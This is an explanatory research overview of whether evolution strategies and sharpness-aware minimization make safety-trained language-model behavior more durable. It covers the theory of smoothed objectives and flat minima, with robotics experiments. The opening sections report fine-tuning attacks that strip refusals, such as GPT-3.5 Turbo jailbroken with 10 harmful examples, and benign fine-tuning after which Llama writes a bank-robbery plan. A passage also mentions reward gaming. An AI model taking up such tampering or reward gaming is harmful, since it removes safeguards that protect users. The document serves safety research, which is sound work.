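# Do Evolution Strategies and Other Perturbation-Based Optimizers Instill More Durable Aligned Behavior?

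## What are perturbation-based optimizers, and what is durable aligned behavior?

Evolution strategies (ES) are methods for training neural networks that add random noise to a network's weights, score the noisy copies on a task, and shift the weights toward the copies that scored well. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which doesn't need this noise. Because ES scores only noisy copies, it favors weights that still work when perturbed. Behavior trained with ES, or with other methods that perturb the weights during training, may therefore be harder to undo, though this is a conjecture.

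The conjecture matters for AI safety because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later training often removes the refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful training examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models further on ordinary datasets, producing 138 new models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions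 and answers, it began its reply with a plan for the robbery. After 200 steps on GSM8K instead, a set of math word problems, it still refused.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can enforce a defense during a stranger's fine-tuning, so any protection an open model has must already be in its weights at release. The optimizer used for safety training is one of the few things the developer still controls.

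### Some vocabulary

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs for a given input. Training adjusts them to lower a loss (a measure of error on the training data) or to raise a reward (a score for how well the network did). Gradient descent uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a scoring rule assigns them rewards, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) allow fine-tuning with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training only some small added matrices.

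### How evolution strategies work

One round of ES has four steps.

1. Perturb. Make a number of copies of the model and add independent random noise to every weight in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is the perturbation scale, written sigma.
2. Score. Run each copy on the task and record its total reward.
3. Weight. Turn each reward into a coefficient that expresses how far the copy did better or worse than the others.
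4. Move. Multiply each copy's noise by its coefficient, average the results, and add a small fraction of that average to the original weights. Then throw the copies away and start again.

*Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example in which four copies of a model earn rewards of 20, 10, 6 and 4. The average is 10. A common method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives coefficients of about 1.62, 0, −0.65 and −0.97. ES then moves the model toward the first copy's noise and away from the noise of the third and fourth, while the second copy's noise has no effect. ES uses only the reward from each copy and does not use backpropagation.

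Reinforcement learning also depends on random variation, but it varies the outputs, drawing several answers from one set of weights and strengthening whatever led to the better ones. ES varies the weights instead, so each perturbed copy of the model can answer deterministically. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post about the method, describes reinforcement learning as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. It also cautions against reading much into the name, since the mathematics has little in common with biological evolution.

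The second step is the reason ES might produce more durable behavior. Weights that perform very well but sit on a narrow peak will score badly under ES, because most noisy copies fall off the peak, while slightly worse weights in the middle of a broad plateau will score well. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether this matters. One thought that ES estimates the same gradient as reinforcement learning, and so would be surprised to see different high-level behavior. Another replied that ES should end up in wider basins, which are regions of weight space where a behavior stays nearly the same. A skeptic granted that sizable noise changes the objective and could favor wide basins, but saw no reason why gaming the reward should be a more brittle strategy than honest work. This is a serious doubt, because if bad behavior can also occupy a wide basin, a method that finds wide basins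 will preserve it just as well.

ES is a form of zeroth-order optimization, which covers any training method that estimates its update direction from values of the objective alone. "Perturbation-based optimizer" is a broader term for any optimizer that perturbs the weights during training and uses the result, including some that rely on backpropagation. The best known of these is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and uses the gradient there to update the current weights.

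### From wind tunnels to language models

ES predates most of the machine learning methods it now competes with. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces it to students at the Technical University of Berlin who wanted to optimize physical objects. In June 1964 they put a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow and adjusted its shape by changing all the variables at once, slightly and at random, and keeping each change unless it made things worse. This worked better than either adjusting one variable at a time or using a method modeled on following the gradient. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, who developed the early theory of ES in their 1970s dissertations, soon moved from one parent and one offspring to whole populations.

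*Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaced the evolving population with a probability distribution. The algorithm draws samples from the distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution toward higher expected score. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that a simplified version could train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. With 1,440 processors working in parallel, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. But on tasks where backpropagation can compute the exact gradient, such as recognizing handwritten digits, OpenAI found ES up to 1,000 times slower.

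For some years after that, researchers used ES only on networks of a few million weights at most, and they usually assumed that random search in billions of dimensions would be hopeless. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to eight billion weights. They used only 30 noisy copies per round, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Other groups have since used the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies it to a reward that depends on two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its answer about its own knowledge. The relationship between the two is awkward to train by ordinary gradient descent on individual examples.

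### What counts as aligned behavior

Broadly, alignment means that an AI system's behavior fits what people intend and value. Researchers can't measure this directly, so experiments on durability use narrower proxies.

The most common test of aligned behavior is whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers send it a few hundred such requests, and a second language model judges how many of the answers help. Another test is whether a model pursues the objective its developers meant or a shortcut that scores well. If the reward is for brevity, for example, the model should answer briefly, but it may instead give a reply so short that it leaves the question unanswered. Researchers also test whether a model lacks knowledge that its developers tried to remove or keep out, such as information useful for biological weapons. Unlearning is training meant to remove such knowledge after the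 model has learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the material out of the data before the model trains on it. Hossain and colleagues call safeguards of this type ignorance-based, as opposed to refusal-based. The distinction matters for durability because fine-tuning that breaks a refusal exposes knowledge the model already had, while an ignorant model would have to learn it.

All of these are behaviors, not values. Cao and colleagues show that a model can comply with harmful requests even when its internal activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each original model's activations to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including those that complied with most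 harmful requests. In a related experiment, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 safety examples were enough to restore refusals that 100 harmless examples had broken. So a fall in refusals need not mean that a model has changed deeply. Likewise, refusals that survive later training are not evidence that avoiding harm is one of the model's values.

### Four kinds of disturbance

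Durability is how much disturbance of a stated kind a trained behavior withstands before it falls below a stated level. The definition has to specify the kind because a behavior can withstand one kind and fail under another. Four kinds come up repeatedly, listed here in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

The mildest disturbance is random noise in the weights, or the similar effect of quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory. Neither targets a particular behavior. The next mildest is benign fine-tuning, a short run on harmless data, which can do surprising damage. Guo and colleagues tested a Llama model with extra refusal training that complied with none of their harmful requests. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, it complied with 85.7%. Continued training on another task lasts longer, so small changes can add up. When fine-tuned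 with low-rank adapters, the standard Llama model in the same study complied with 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the hardest for aligned behavior to survive, because someone chooses the data and settings to break it. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, even excluding attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth. Tampering is deliberate change of this sort, and drift is unintended change from compression or from later training for another purpose.

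The order is a rule of thumb. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights of the standard Llama model instead of using adapters, compliance was already 75.4% after 100 examples and was 71.2% after 5,000. Results can even conflict for the same model and dataset. Cao and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems left its refusals intact, but in *RefusalGuard* (2026) the same problems damaged them substantially, although less than openly harmful data did. Both studies used low-rank adapters, so other details of the training evidently matter a good deal.

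### Putting a number on durability

A simple measure of durability is a behavior's half-life, the number of fine-tuning steps until it loses half its strength. Suppose model A refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests at release, 70 after 50 steps of fine-tuning and 48 after 100 steps, so its half-life is 100 steps. Model B refuses only 80 at release but takes 300 steps to fall to 40, so its half-life is 300 steps. Model B is more durable, even though model A is safer at release. If a study reported only the refusal rate after 50 steps, readers could easily confuse safety at release with durability.

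Real curves are less tidy. Cao and colleagues also tested some of their models partway through fine-tuning with adapters. Among the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. A model that began by refusing nearly all harmful requests would still refuse about three quarters of them after 200 steps, so its half-life would be longer than that, even though most of the increase in compliance came in the first 50 steps. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals much more. On instruction-style data, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance from 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4% in 200 steps, so the half-life was under 200 steps in all nine runs.

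However, a step with a high learning rate or a large batch can have a much larger effect than one without. *Deep Ignorance* compares earlier studies of tamper resistance by the largest number of fine-tuning steps they tried, and treats the comparison as rough for this reason. A worse problem is that, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defenses hold for thousands or tens of thousands of steps, whereas the best result under testing by outsiders is several hundred. A fair test of ES would therefore start from two models with equally strong behavior, one trained by ES and one by gradient descent, and tune the attack separately against each.

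### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Say a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer then fine-tunes it to answer questions about tax law. Either could use ES. If the company does, the question is whether behavior installed by ES survives later training of any kind. If the customer does, the question is whether training with ES preserves behavior the model already had. The literature often conflates these questions, but evidence on one is of little use for answering the other. For instance, the gap between 2.4% and 75.4% compliance after 100 examples reflects how much the later training disturbed an existing behavior. It doesn't show that one way of installing refusals makes them last longer than another.

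ES could make newly trained behavior durable and still damage behavior learned earlier. Even if a method ends on a broad plateau, it may have to move the weights a long way to get there, which could destroy older behavior. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES does cause this kind of forgetting.

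## What does an optimizer that perturbs the weights maximize?

Because ES scores only noisy copies of a model, it raises the average reward of the copies, which can differ from the reward of the model itself. To make this precise, write θ for the full list of a network's weights and f(θ) for the reward the network earns with them. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per weight, each an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noisy copy then has the weights θ + σε, where σ is the perturbation scale. The smoothed objective is

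J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of ε.

Salimans and colleagues compare this to applying a Gaussian blur to the original reward. Each point in a blurred photograph is an average of the points around it, and J is likewise an average of f over nearby settings of the weights. Apart from any effect on durability, blurring makes the reward easier to optimize. An answer to a math problem is either right or wrong, so f may jump at some settings of the weights and stay level everywhere else, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, but J still changes smoothly. Conventional reinforcement learning gets around the same problem by averaging over varied answers instead of varied weights, so its average includes no penalty for weights on a narrow peak.

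J reflects only what the reward measures. If the customer fine-tunes a model on tax law with ES, noise that breaks the model's refusals doesn't lower J unless the reward also depends on those refusals. The definition of J therefore gives no reason to expect earlier safety training to survive.

### Estimating the gradient from scores alone

To climb J, an optimizer needs its gradient, and a short calculation shows how to get it without backpropagation. A noisy copy z = θ + σε is a random point from a Gaussian distribution centered on θ. Moving θ doesn't change the reward at any given z. It only changes how likely each z is. If p(z) is the probability density at z, its gradient with respect to θ is p(z)(z − θ)/σ², which means that moving the center toward z makes z more likely. J is the integral of f(z)p(z) over all z, so its gradient is the average of f(z)(z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, this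 simplifies to

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε].

The right-hand side contains rewards and noise but no derivative of f. ES estimates this side by averaging reward times noise over its copies and dividing by σ. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected result because ε averages to zero, so ES can subtract the average reward to make the estimate less noisy, as in the example with four copies.

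A two-sided version tests each noise vector in both directions. Since −ε is exactly as likely as ε, the gradient also equals

∇J(θ) = (1/(2σ)) E[(f(θ + σε) − f(θ − σε)) ε].

If σ is 0.1 and the two copies earn 0.7 and 0.5, the estimated slope along ε is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so this pair contributes 1 times ε to the update. Two-point zeroth-order methods use the same formula, usually to decrease a loss instead of increasing a reward. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a version that subtracts f(θ), the reward at the center. At the bottom of a symmetric bowl, where the true slope is zero, the two-sided estimate is exactly zero, while the other version still returns noise. On a straight slope, subtracting the center is more accurate for the same number of evaluations. Both estimates have expected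 value ∇J.

In practice, ES often departs from J slightly. For example, Salimans and colleagues replace the rewards with their ranks before each update, so that a few extreme copies can't dominate it. The lowest-ranked copy then counts the same whether it loses all its reward or scores just below the next copy. ES still moves away from weights where many copies do badly.

### Why averaging penalizes curvature

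A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there. Applied to a noisy copy, it gives

f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ ε·∇f(θ) + (σ²/2) εᵀH(θ)ε.

H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries measure how f curves along each weight separately, and the other entries measure how the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. Averaging over ε removes the middle term, because noise in opposite directions cancels out. The off-diagonal entries of H drop out for the same reason. The square of each random number averages to 1, so the diagonal entries remain, and their sum is called the trace:

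J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) Tr H(θ).

The trace is the total curvature over all the weights. At a peak of the reward, f curves downward and the trace is negative, so J is lower than f, and the gap is larger for sharper peaks. If f is a loss to be minimized, the trace is positive at a minimum, so the term again penalizes sharpness. The penalty is proportional to σ², so reducing σ tenfold makes it a hundred times weaker.

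### An example with two peaks

Suppose a network has two weights and its reward has two Gaussian peaks. One has a height of 1.0 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.05, and the other has a height of 0.9 and a width of 0.5. They are far enough apart not to overlap. Blurring a Gaussian peak with Gaussian noise makes it lower and wider. In two dimensions, a peak of height h and width s has height h·s²/(s² + σ²) after blurring, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

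| Perturbation scale σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Broad peak after smoothing | Higher peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | Narrow |
| 0.005 | 0.990 | 0.900 | Narrow |
| 0.0168 | 0.899 | 0.899 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.891 | Broad |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.865 | Broad |

The peaks tie near σ = 0.017, about a third of the narrow peak's width, so fairly mild noise is enough to reverse the ranking. At σ = 0.1, the more robust weights that maximize J earn a reward of 0.9 without noise, although other weights earn 1.0. Choromanski and colleagues note more generally that the best weights for J may be far from the best weights for f.

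The trace formula is reliable only when the noise is small compared with the width of the peak. For the narrow peak in the example, it gives a smoothed height of 0.990 at σ = 0.005, which is correct to three decimals, but −3 at σ = 0.1, where the true value is 0.200. With larger noise, the smoothed height depends on the shape of the whole neighborhood.

Adding weights strengthens the effect. With 200 weights, the same two peaks would tie at a σ of only about 0.0016, because the noise could push a copy off the narrow peak in 200 directions. The effect is weaker in large networks than this example suggests, because the objective is nearly flat in most directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, estimated the trace while fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, and found values far smaller than the number of weights.

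Training won't necessarily reach the higher peak in J, because ES climbs from wherever it starts. If it starts on the narrow peak and the broad one is far away, none of the copies will land near the broad peak, and the run will probably stay where it is. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so smoothing the objective can only affect which solution ES finds among those within reach of that model.

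### When the noise shrinks to zero

As σ approaches zero, J approaches f and the preference for broad peaks vanishes. The two-sided formula then measures the slope of f along random directions, and its average is the ordinary gradient. ES with very small noise is therefore an inefficient form of gradient descent. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses toy landscapes and simulated walking robots to argue that ES with larger noise behaves differently, because it optimizes a distribution of weights rather than a single point.

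This difference depends on keeping σ fixed. Some forms of ES adjust the spread of the noise during training as well as its center. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) points out that the noise distribution can then collapse to a single point, which makes the problem equivalent to optimizing f. In the two-peak example, an optimizer that could choose σ would do best by moving to the narrow peak and setting σ to zero. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ and kept it constant, so their method still penalized sharpness.

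Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the role of σ with a simple test function. In its smallest version, a model multiplies two weights, y and z, and the loss is (yz − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever the product is 1, such as at y = 10, z = 0.1 and at y = z = 1. The model computes the same function at both points, but the trace is 100.01 at the first and 2 at the second. Raising z by 0.1 changes the product from 1 to 2 at the first point, but only from 1 to 1.1 at the second. Flatness therefore depends on the weights, even when the behavior they produce is the same. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) cites a related result that rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp while it still generalizes well.

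Zhang and colleagues ran a version with 200 weights. The trace hardly changed under gradient descent or under the zeroth-order method in the limit of zero noise, but it fell steadily with σ = 0.1. Larger values of σ flattened the solution more but left a larger error in the loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for very small steps, the expected imbalance between the two halves of the weights shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2σ². At their step size of 0.001, that rate halves the imbalance about every 35,000 steps if σ is 0.1, but only about every 3.5 million steps if σ is 0.01. So even when there is a pull toward flat weights, it can be too slow to matter in a short training run.

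### Bias in the objective and noise in the estimate

ES differs from exact gradient descent in two ways. First, it maximizes J instead of f, and σ controls the size of this bias. Second, its gradient estimate is noisy because it samples only a few of the possible directions. Adding copies reduces the noise, but it brings the estimate closer to ∇J, not ∇f. Even with infinitely many copies, ES with σ = 0.1 would still rank the broad peak higher. With a tiny σ and few copies, its path would be erratic, but the smoothed objective would barely penalize narrow peaks.

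The noise can be very large. Choromanski and colleagues measure it by the expected squared distance between the estimate and ∇J. When J is linear in the d weights, N two-sided pairs give an expected squared error of (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For a million weights and 100 pairs, that factor is about 10,000, so the error in a single update is roughly 100 times as long as the true gradient. Training can still make progress because the errors point in random directions and partly cancel over many updates, while the true gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way.

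Ordinary training makes noisy updates too, because it usually calculates each gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. Noisy updates therefore don't set ES apart. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) reports an average correlation of only about 39% between the gradients from two random mini-batches of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

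### Sharpness-aware minimization

SAM also looks at nearby weights, but it uses the worst of them instead of the average. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to help models perform well on new data, not to make their behavior durable. If L(θ) is the training loss, SAM tries to find

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ).

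Here δ is a change to the weights, ‖δ‖ is its length, and ρ is the largest length allowed. The inner maximum is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, and the outer minimization chooses weights that make this loss as low as possible. Foret and colleagues split the objective into the ordinary loss plus a sharpness term, which is how much the loss can rise within that distance.

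Finding the true worst point would be expensive, so SAM takes a shortcut:

1. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so that δ = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step using the second gradient.

So each update needs two rounds of backpropagation instead of one. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes a more general version that may take several uphill steps before the downhill one. The method also works with rewards. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) train image generators to maximize the lowest reward nearby.

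SAM's exact objective would also favor the broad peak in the earlier example. With ρ = 0.05, the default Foret and colleagues recommend, the lowest reward within that distance of the peak's center is 0.607 for the narrow peak and 0.896 for the broad one. ρ and σ are on different scales, because ρ limits the length of the whole perturbation while σ applies to each weight separately. The total length of the noise in ES is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, so in a network with a million weights, random noise with a length of 0.05 corresponds to a σ of about 0.00005.

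Near a minimum, the worst small perturbation follows the direction of greatest curvature, so an exact version of SAM would penalize the largest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) rather than the sum of the curvatures. The two penalties can rank minima differently. Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 10 and 1 in two perpendicular directions, and another has curvatures of 6 and 6. The first has the lower sum (11 against 12), but the second has the lower largest curvature (6 against 10).

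The shortcut makes SAM's actual effect harder to predict. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM reduces the largest curvature when each step uses the whole training set, but reduces the trace, the same quantity ES penalizes, when each step uses a single example. The proofs assume that ρ and the learning rate are small and that the minima form a connected surface. Most training uses mini-batches, which fall between the two cases, and the key step of the proofs may not hold for them.

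### Reaching flat weights with backpropagation

An optimizer can also optimize J with backpropagation. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy copy, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Zhang and colleagues note that this also minimizes the smoothed loss on average. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of unlearning, treats this method as a form of randomized smoothing, which means averaging a function over random noise. The method requires a differentiable loss, but its updates are usually much less noisy than those of ES.

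If the smoothed objective makes behavior trained with ES more durable, gradient descent on noisy weights should produce similar durability at the same σ. If ES still does better, something else must be the cause, perhaps its noisier updates or the path it takes through weight space. Comparing ES with plain gradient descent can't separate these explanations.

Plain mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no explicit penalty on sharpness but often finds flat solutions anyway. One reason is that the learning rate limits how sharp a stable minimum can be. In a direction with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of a valley by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore makes any minimum with a curvature above 200 unstable. Noise is another reason.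 Zhang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both cite proofs that SGD with random errors in the training labels drifts toward minima with a smaller trace.

| Method | Where it evaluates the model | What it penalizes besides the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ES and two-point zeroth-order methods | At random nearby weights, using scores only | The trace, multiplied by σ²/2 |
| Gradient descent on noisy weights | At random nearby weights, using backpropagation | The trace, multiplied by σ²/2 |
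| SAM, whole training set per step | Near the worst weights within a distance ρ | The largest curvature |
| SAM, one example per step | Near the worst weights for that example | The trace |
| Plain SGD | At the current weights | Nothing explicitly, but large learning rates limit the largest curvature and label noise reduces the trace |

The entries for the first two methods hold only for small σ.

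### A theorem about flat minima

The trace formula describes what ES rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach flat weights. Zhang and colleagues proved such a guarantee for the two-point zeroth-order method. They define a flat minimum as one with the smallest trace among all weights that minimize the loss. Their proof requires strong assumptions about the loss. It must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It must also be three times continuously differentiable, with limits on how fast its first three derivatives can change.

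Let d be the number of weights and τ any small positive tolerance. The theorem concerns a point chosen at random from a training run with a step size proportional to 1/d and a σ proportional to √τ/d^(3/2). After a number of steps proportional to d⁴/τ², the expected trace at that point is within τ of its smallest possible value, and the expected loss is within an amount proportional to τ/d² of its minimum. Earlier analyses treated the trace term as an error to keep small, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as part of the objective and showed that the method minimizes it.

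The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the loss is convex, which isn't true of language models. The theorem covers movement along the floor of a single valley toward its flattest part. It doesn't cover a choice like the one between the two peaks, because a convex loss can't have two separate valleys. Zhang and colleagues say the analysis extends to a region where the loss is locally convex, if training starts inside it, but they leave the general case to future work.

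The theorem's numbers are also far from those used in practice. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 16. For a model with 355 million weights, 1/d^(3/2) is about 10⁻¹³, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 or 0.002 to fine-tune RoBERTa-Large. The exact requirement includes unknown constants, and a method can work well outside the conditions of a proof. Still, the theorem is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size in a language model.

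Their experiments show the same divide. On two convex problems, support vector machines and logistic regression with 10,000 weights, the zeroth-order method reached about the same loss and accuracy as gradient descent but consistently found flatter solutions. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to classify sentences by sentiment or topic, using the whole training set at each step to avoid mini-batch noise. Both methods reduced the estimated trace, but in most cases gradient descent ended with a smaller trace, lower loss and higher accuracy. They suggest that gradient descent's large learning rate might explain its smaller trace.

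That result weakens the argument that ES must produce flatter language models than gradient descent, but it isn't conclusive. The estimates used noise with a scale of 0.0001, 10 to 20 times smaller than in training. A model can have higher curvature at that scale and still lose less performance under larger perturbations, as the failure of the trace formula at σ = 0.1 illustrates. Testing whether ES makes a model more robust therefore requires perturbing the trained weights at several scales.

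## What did experiments before language models find?

Lehman and colleagues provided the main early evidence. They compared ES with finite differences on toy problems, then with two other training methods on a simulated robot. Finite differences change the weights by a tiny amount and measure the effect, which estimates the slope of the reward itself rather than the slope of the smoothed objective.

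### Toy landscapes

Each toy problem has only two weights, so its reward can be pictured as a landscape of hills and valleys. Lehman and colleagues ran ES on each landscape with several perturbation scales.

| Landscape | ES with large noise | ES with small noise |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill whose top is a pit with zero reward | σ = 0.16: settles in the middle of the pit | σ = 0.002: stays at the edge of the pit, like finite differences |
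| Narrowing Path: a ridge that gets thinner as it rises | σ = 0.12: stops early | σ = 0.0005: gets further, while finite differences reach the end |
| Fleeting Peaks: a slope with small peaks on the way up | σ = 0.16: passes over the small peaks and reaches the top | σ = 0.002: sticks on the first small peak, like finite differences |
| Gradient Gap: a slope with a strip of zero reward across it | σ = 0.18: crosses the strip | Smaller σ: can't cross, like finite differences |

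Whether ES behaves like finite differences depends on how wide its noise is compared with the bumps and gaps in the landscape, so no single value of σ marks the change. On Fleeting Peaks, ES with σ = 0.048 moved from one small peak to the next and got stuck on the last, so the change came between 0.002 and 0.048. On the Donut, it came between 0.002 and 0.04.

ES crosses the gap because some of its noisy copies land on the far side and score well. When Lehman and colleagues removed the reward beyond the gap, ES with σ = 0.18 stayed where it was. Finite differences could also cross the gap with enough momentum, a common technique that carries over part of each earlier step, but they went over the edge even when the reward was removed.

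In the Donut with σ = 0.16, the noisy copies do well on average, but the unperturbed model, which a developer would normally deploy, gets no reward. A developer who hopes to get good behavior from ES therefore has to test the unperturbed model separately.

### A simulated humanoid

Lehman and colleagues then used three methods to train networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. ES added noise to the weights with σ = 0.02. A genetic algorithm mutated copies of the network with noise of σ = 0.00224, kept the best 5% and repeated the process. The third method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning that follows gradients instead of perturbing the weights, and it limits how far each update can change the policy (the network's way of choosing actions).

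To compare robustness rather than skill, Lehman and colleagues took policies that all earned a reward of about 6,000, a standard threshold for competent walking. They tested ten independently trained policies from each method as follows:

1. Run the unperturbed policy 1,000 times and average its reward.
2. Make 1,000 copies with random noise of σ = 0.02 in the weights, and average each copy's reward over 100 runs.
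3. Divide the median reward of the copies by the reward of the unperturbed policy.

A score of 0.5 means the median copy earns half as much as the original. ES policies scored significantly higher than policies from either other method (p < 0.01).

Like evolution strategies, the genetic algorithm perturbs weights, but it selects individual mutants, so a mutant on a narrow peak can survive on its own score. Its policies were the least robust, holding up worse under noise of σ = 0.00224 than TRPO's did under noise nine times as large. Perturbing the weights during training is evidently not enough to make policies robust, and a gradient method can make them fairly robust without it. Lehman and colleagues left the reason for TRPO's result to future work. One possibility is that the random variation in its actions during training favors policies that tolerate small errors.

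### Limits of the humanoid test

The test used the same noise that ES had trained on, so the score is close to the quantity ES maximizes. A win for ES therefore mostly confirms that the optimization worked on a network of realistic size, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Lehman and colleagues took σ from Salimans and colleagues, who had chosen it for performance, so it wasn't picked to favor robustness. Still, the result provides little evidence about robustness to other kinds of disturbance.

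Differences in the size of the weights could account for part of the gap. Noise with σ = 0.02 typically changes a weight of 0.1 by 20% but a weight of 0.4 by only 5%, so the test is easier for a method that produces larger weights. Lehman and colleagues didn't compare weight sizes, and scaling the noise to the size of each network's weights would have addressed this problem. Robustness that comes from large weights may help little against quantization, since the rounding steps usually grow with the weights.

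Nobody retrained the policies on a new goal, which is the most important omission for durability. An experimenter could, for instance, have rewarded the humanoids for walking backward and counted the training steps until each one could no longer walk forward. Lehman and colleagues leave open how useful robustness is, but speculate that robust policies might also cope better with a noisy environment or unfamiliar opponents, and might be easier to compress.

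### Disturbed actions and environments

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether policies that are robust to changes in their weights are also robust to other disturbances. Instead of ES, they used SAM, which they added to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a gradient-based method. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained with plain PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while the agent trained with PPO and SAM kept a safer distance. Optimizing for flatness can therefore change what an agent does, as well as how well its behavior withstands noise.

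Their main experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained policies with each method five times in the normal environment, then tested them with random noise in the actions (standard deviation 0.2), a torso 20% heavier, or friction 12% lower. The table gives the share of normal reward that each method's policies kept.

| Robot and method | Noisy actions | Heavier torso | Lower friction |
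|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 31% | 80% | 101% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO with SAM | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Hopper, PPO | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Hopper, PPO with SAM | 61% | 100% | 78% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 12% | 16% | 95% |
| Walker2d, PPO with SAM | 40% | 102% | 101% |

SAM helped in every case except HalfCheetah with lower friction, where plain PPO lost no reward. When actions were noisy, PPO with SAM also kept more of its reward than a method that trains against an adversary pushing the robot, even though SAM's training included no disturbances to the robot.

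The SAM policies were also flatter. The largest curvature fell from about 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. But the size of the drop doesn't predict the size of the benefit. HalfCheetah had the largest drop in curvature but the smallest gain when the torso was made heavier, though it also had the least room to improve.

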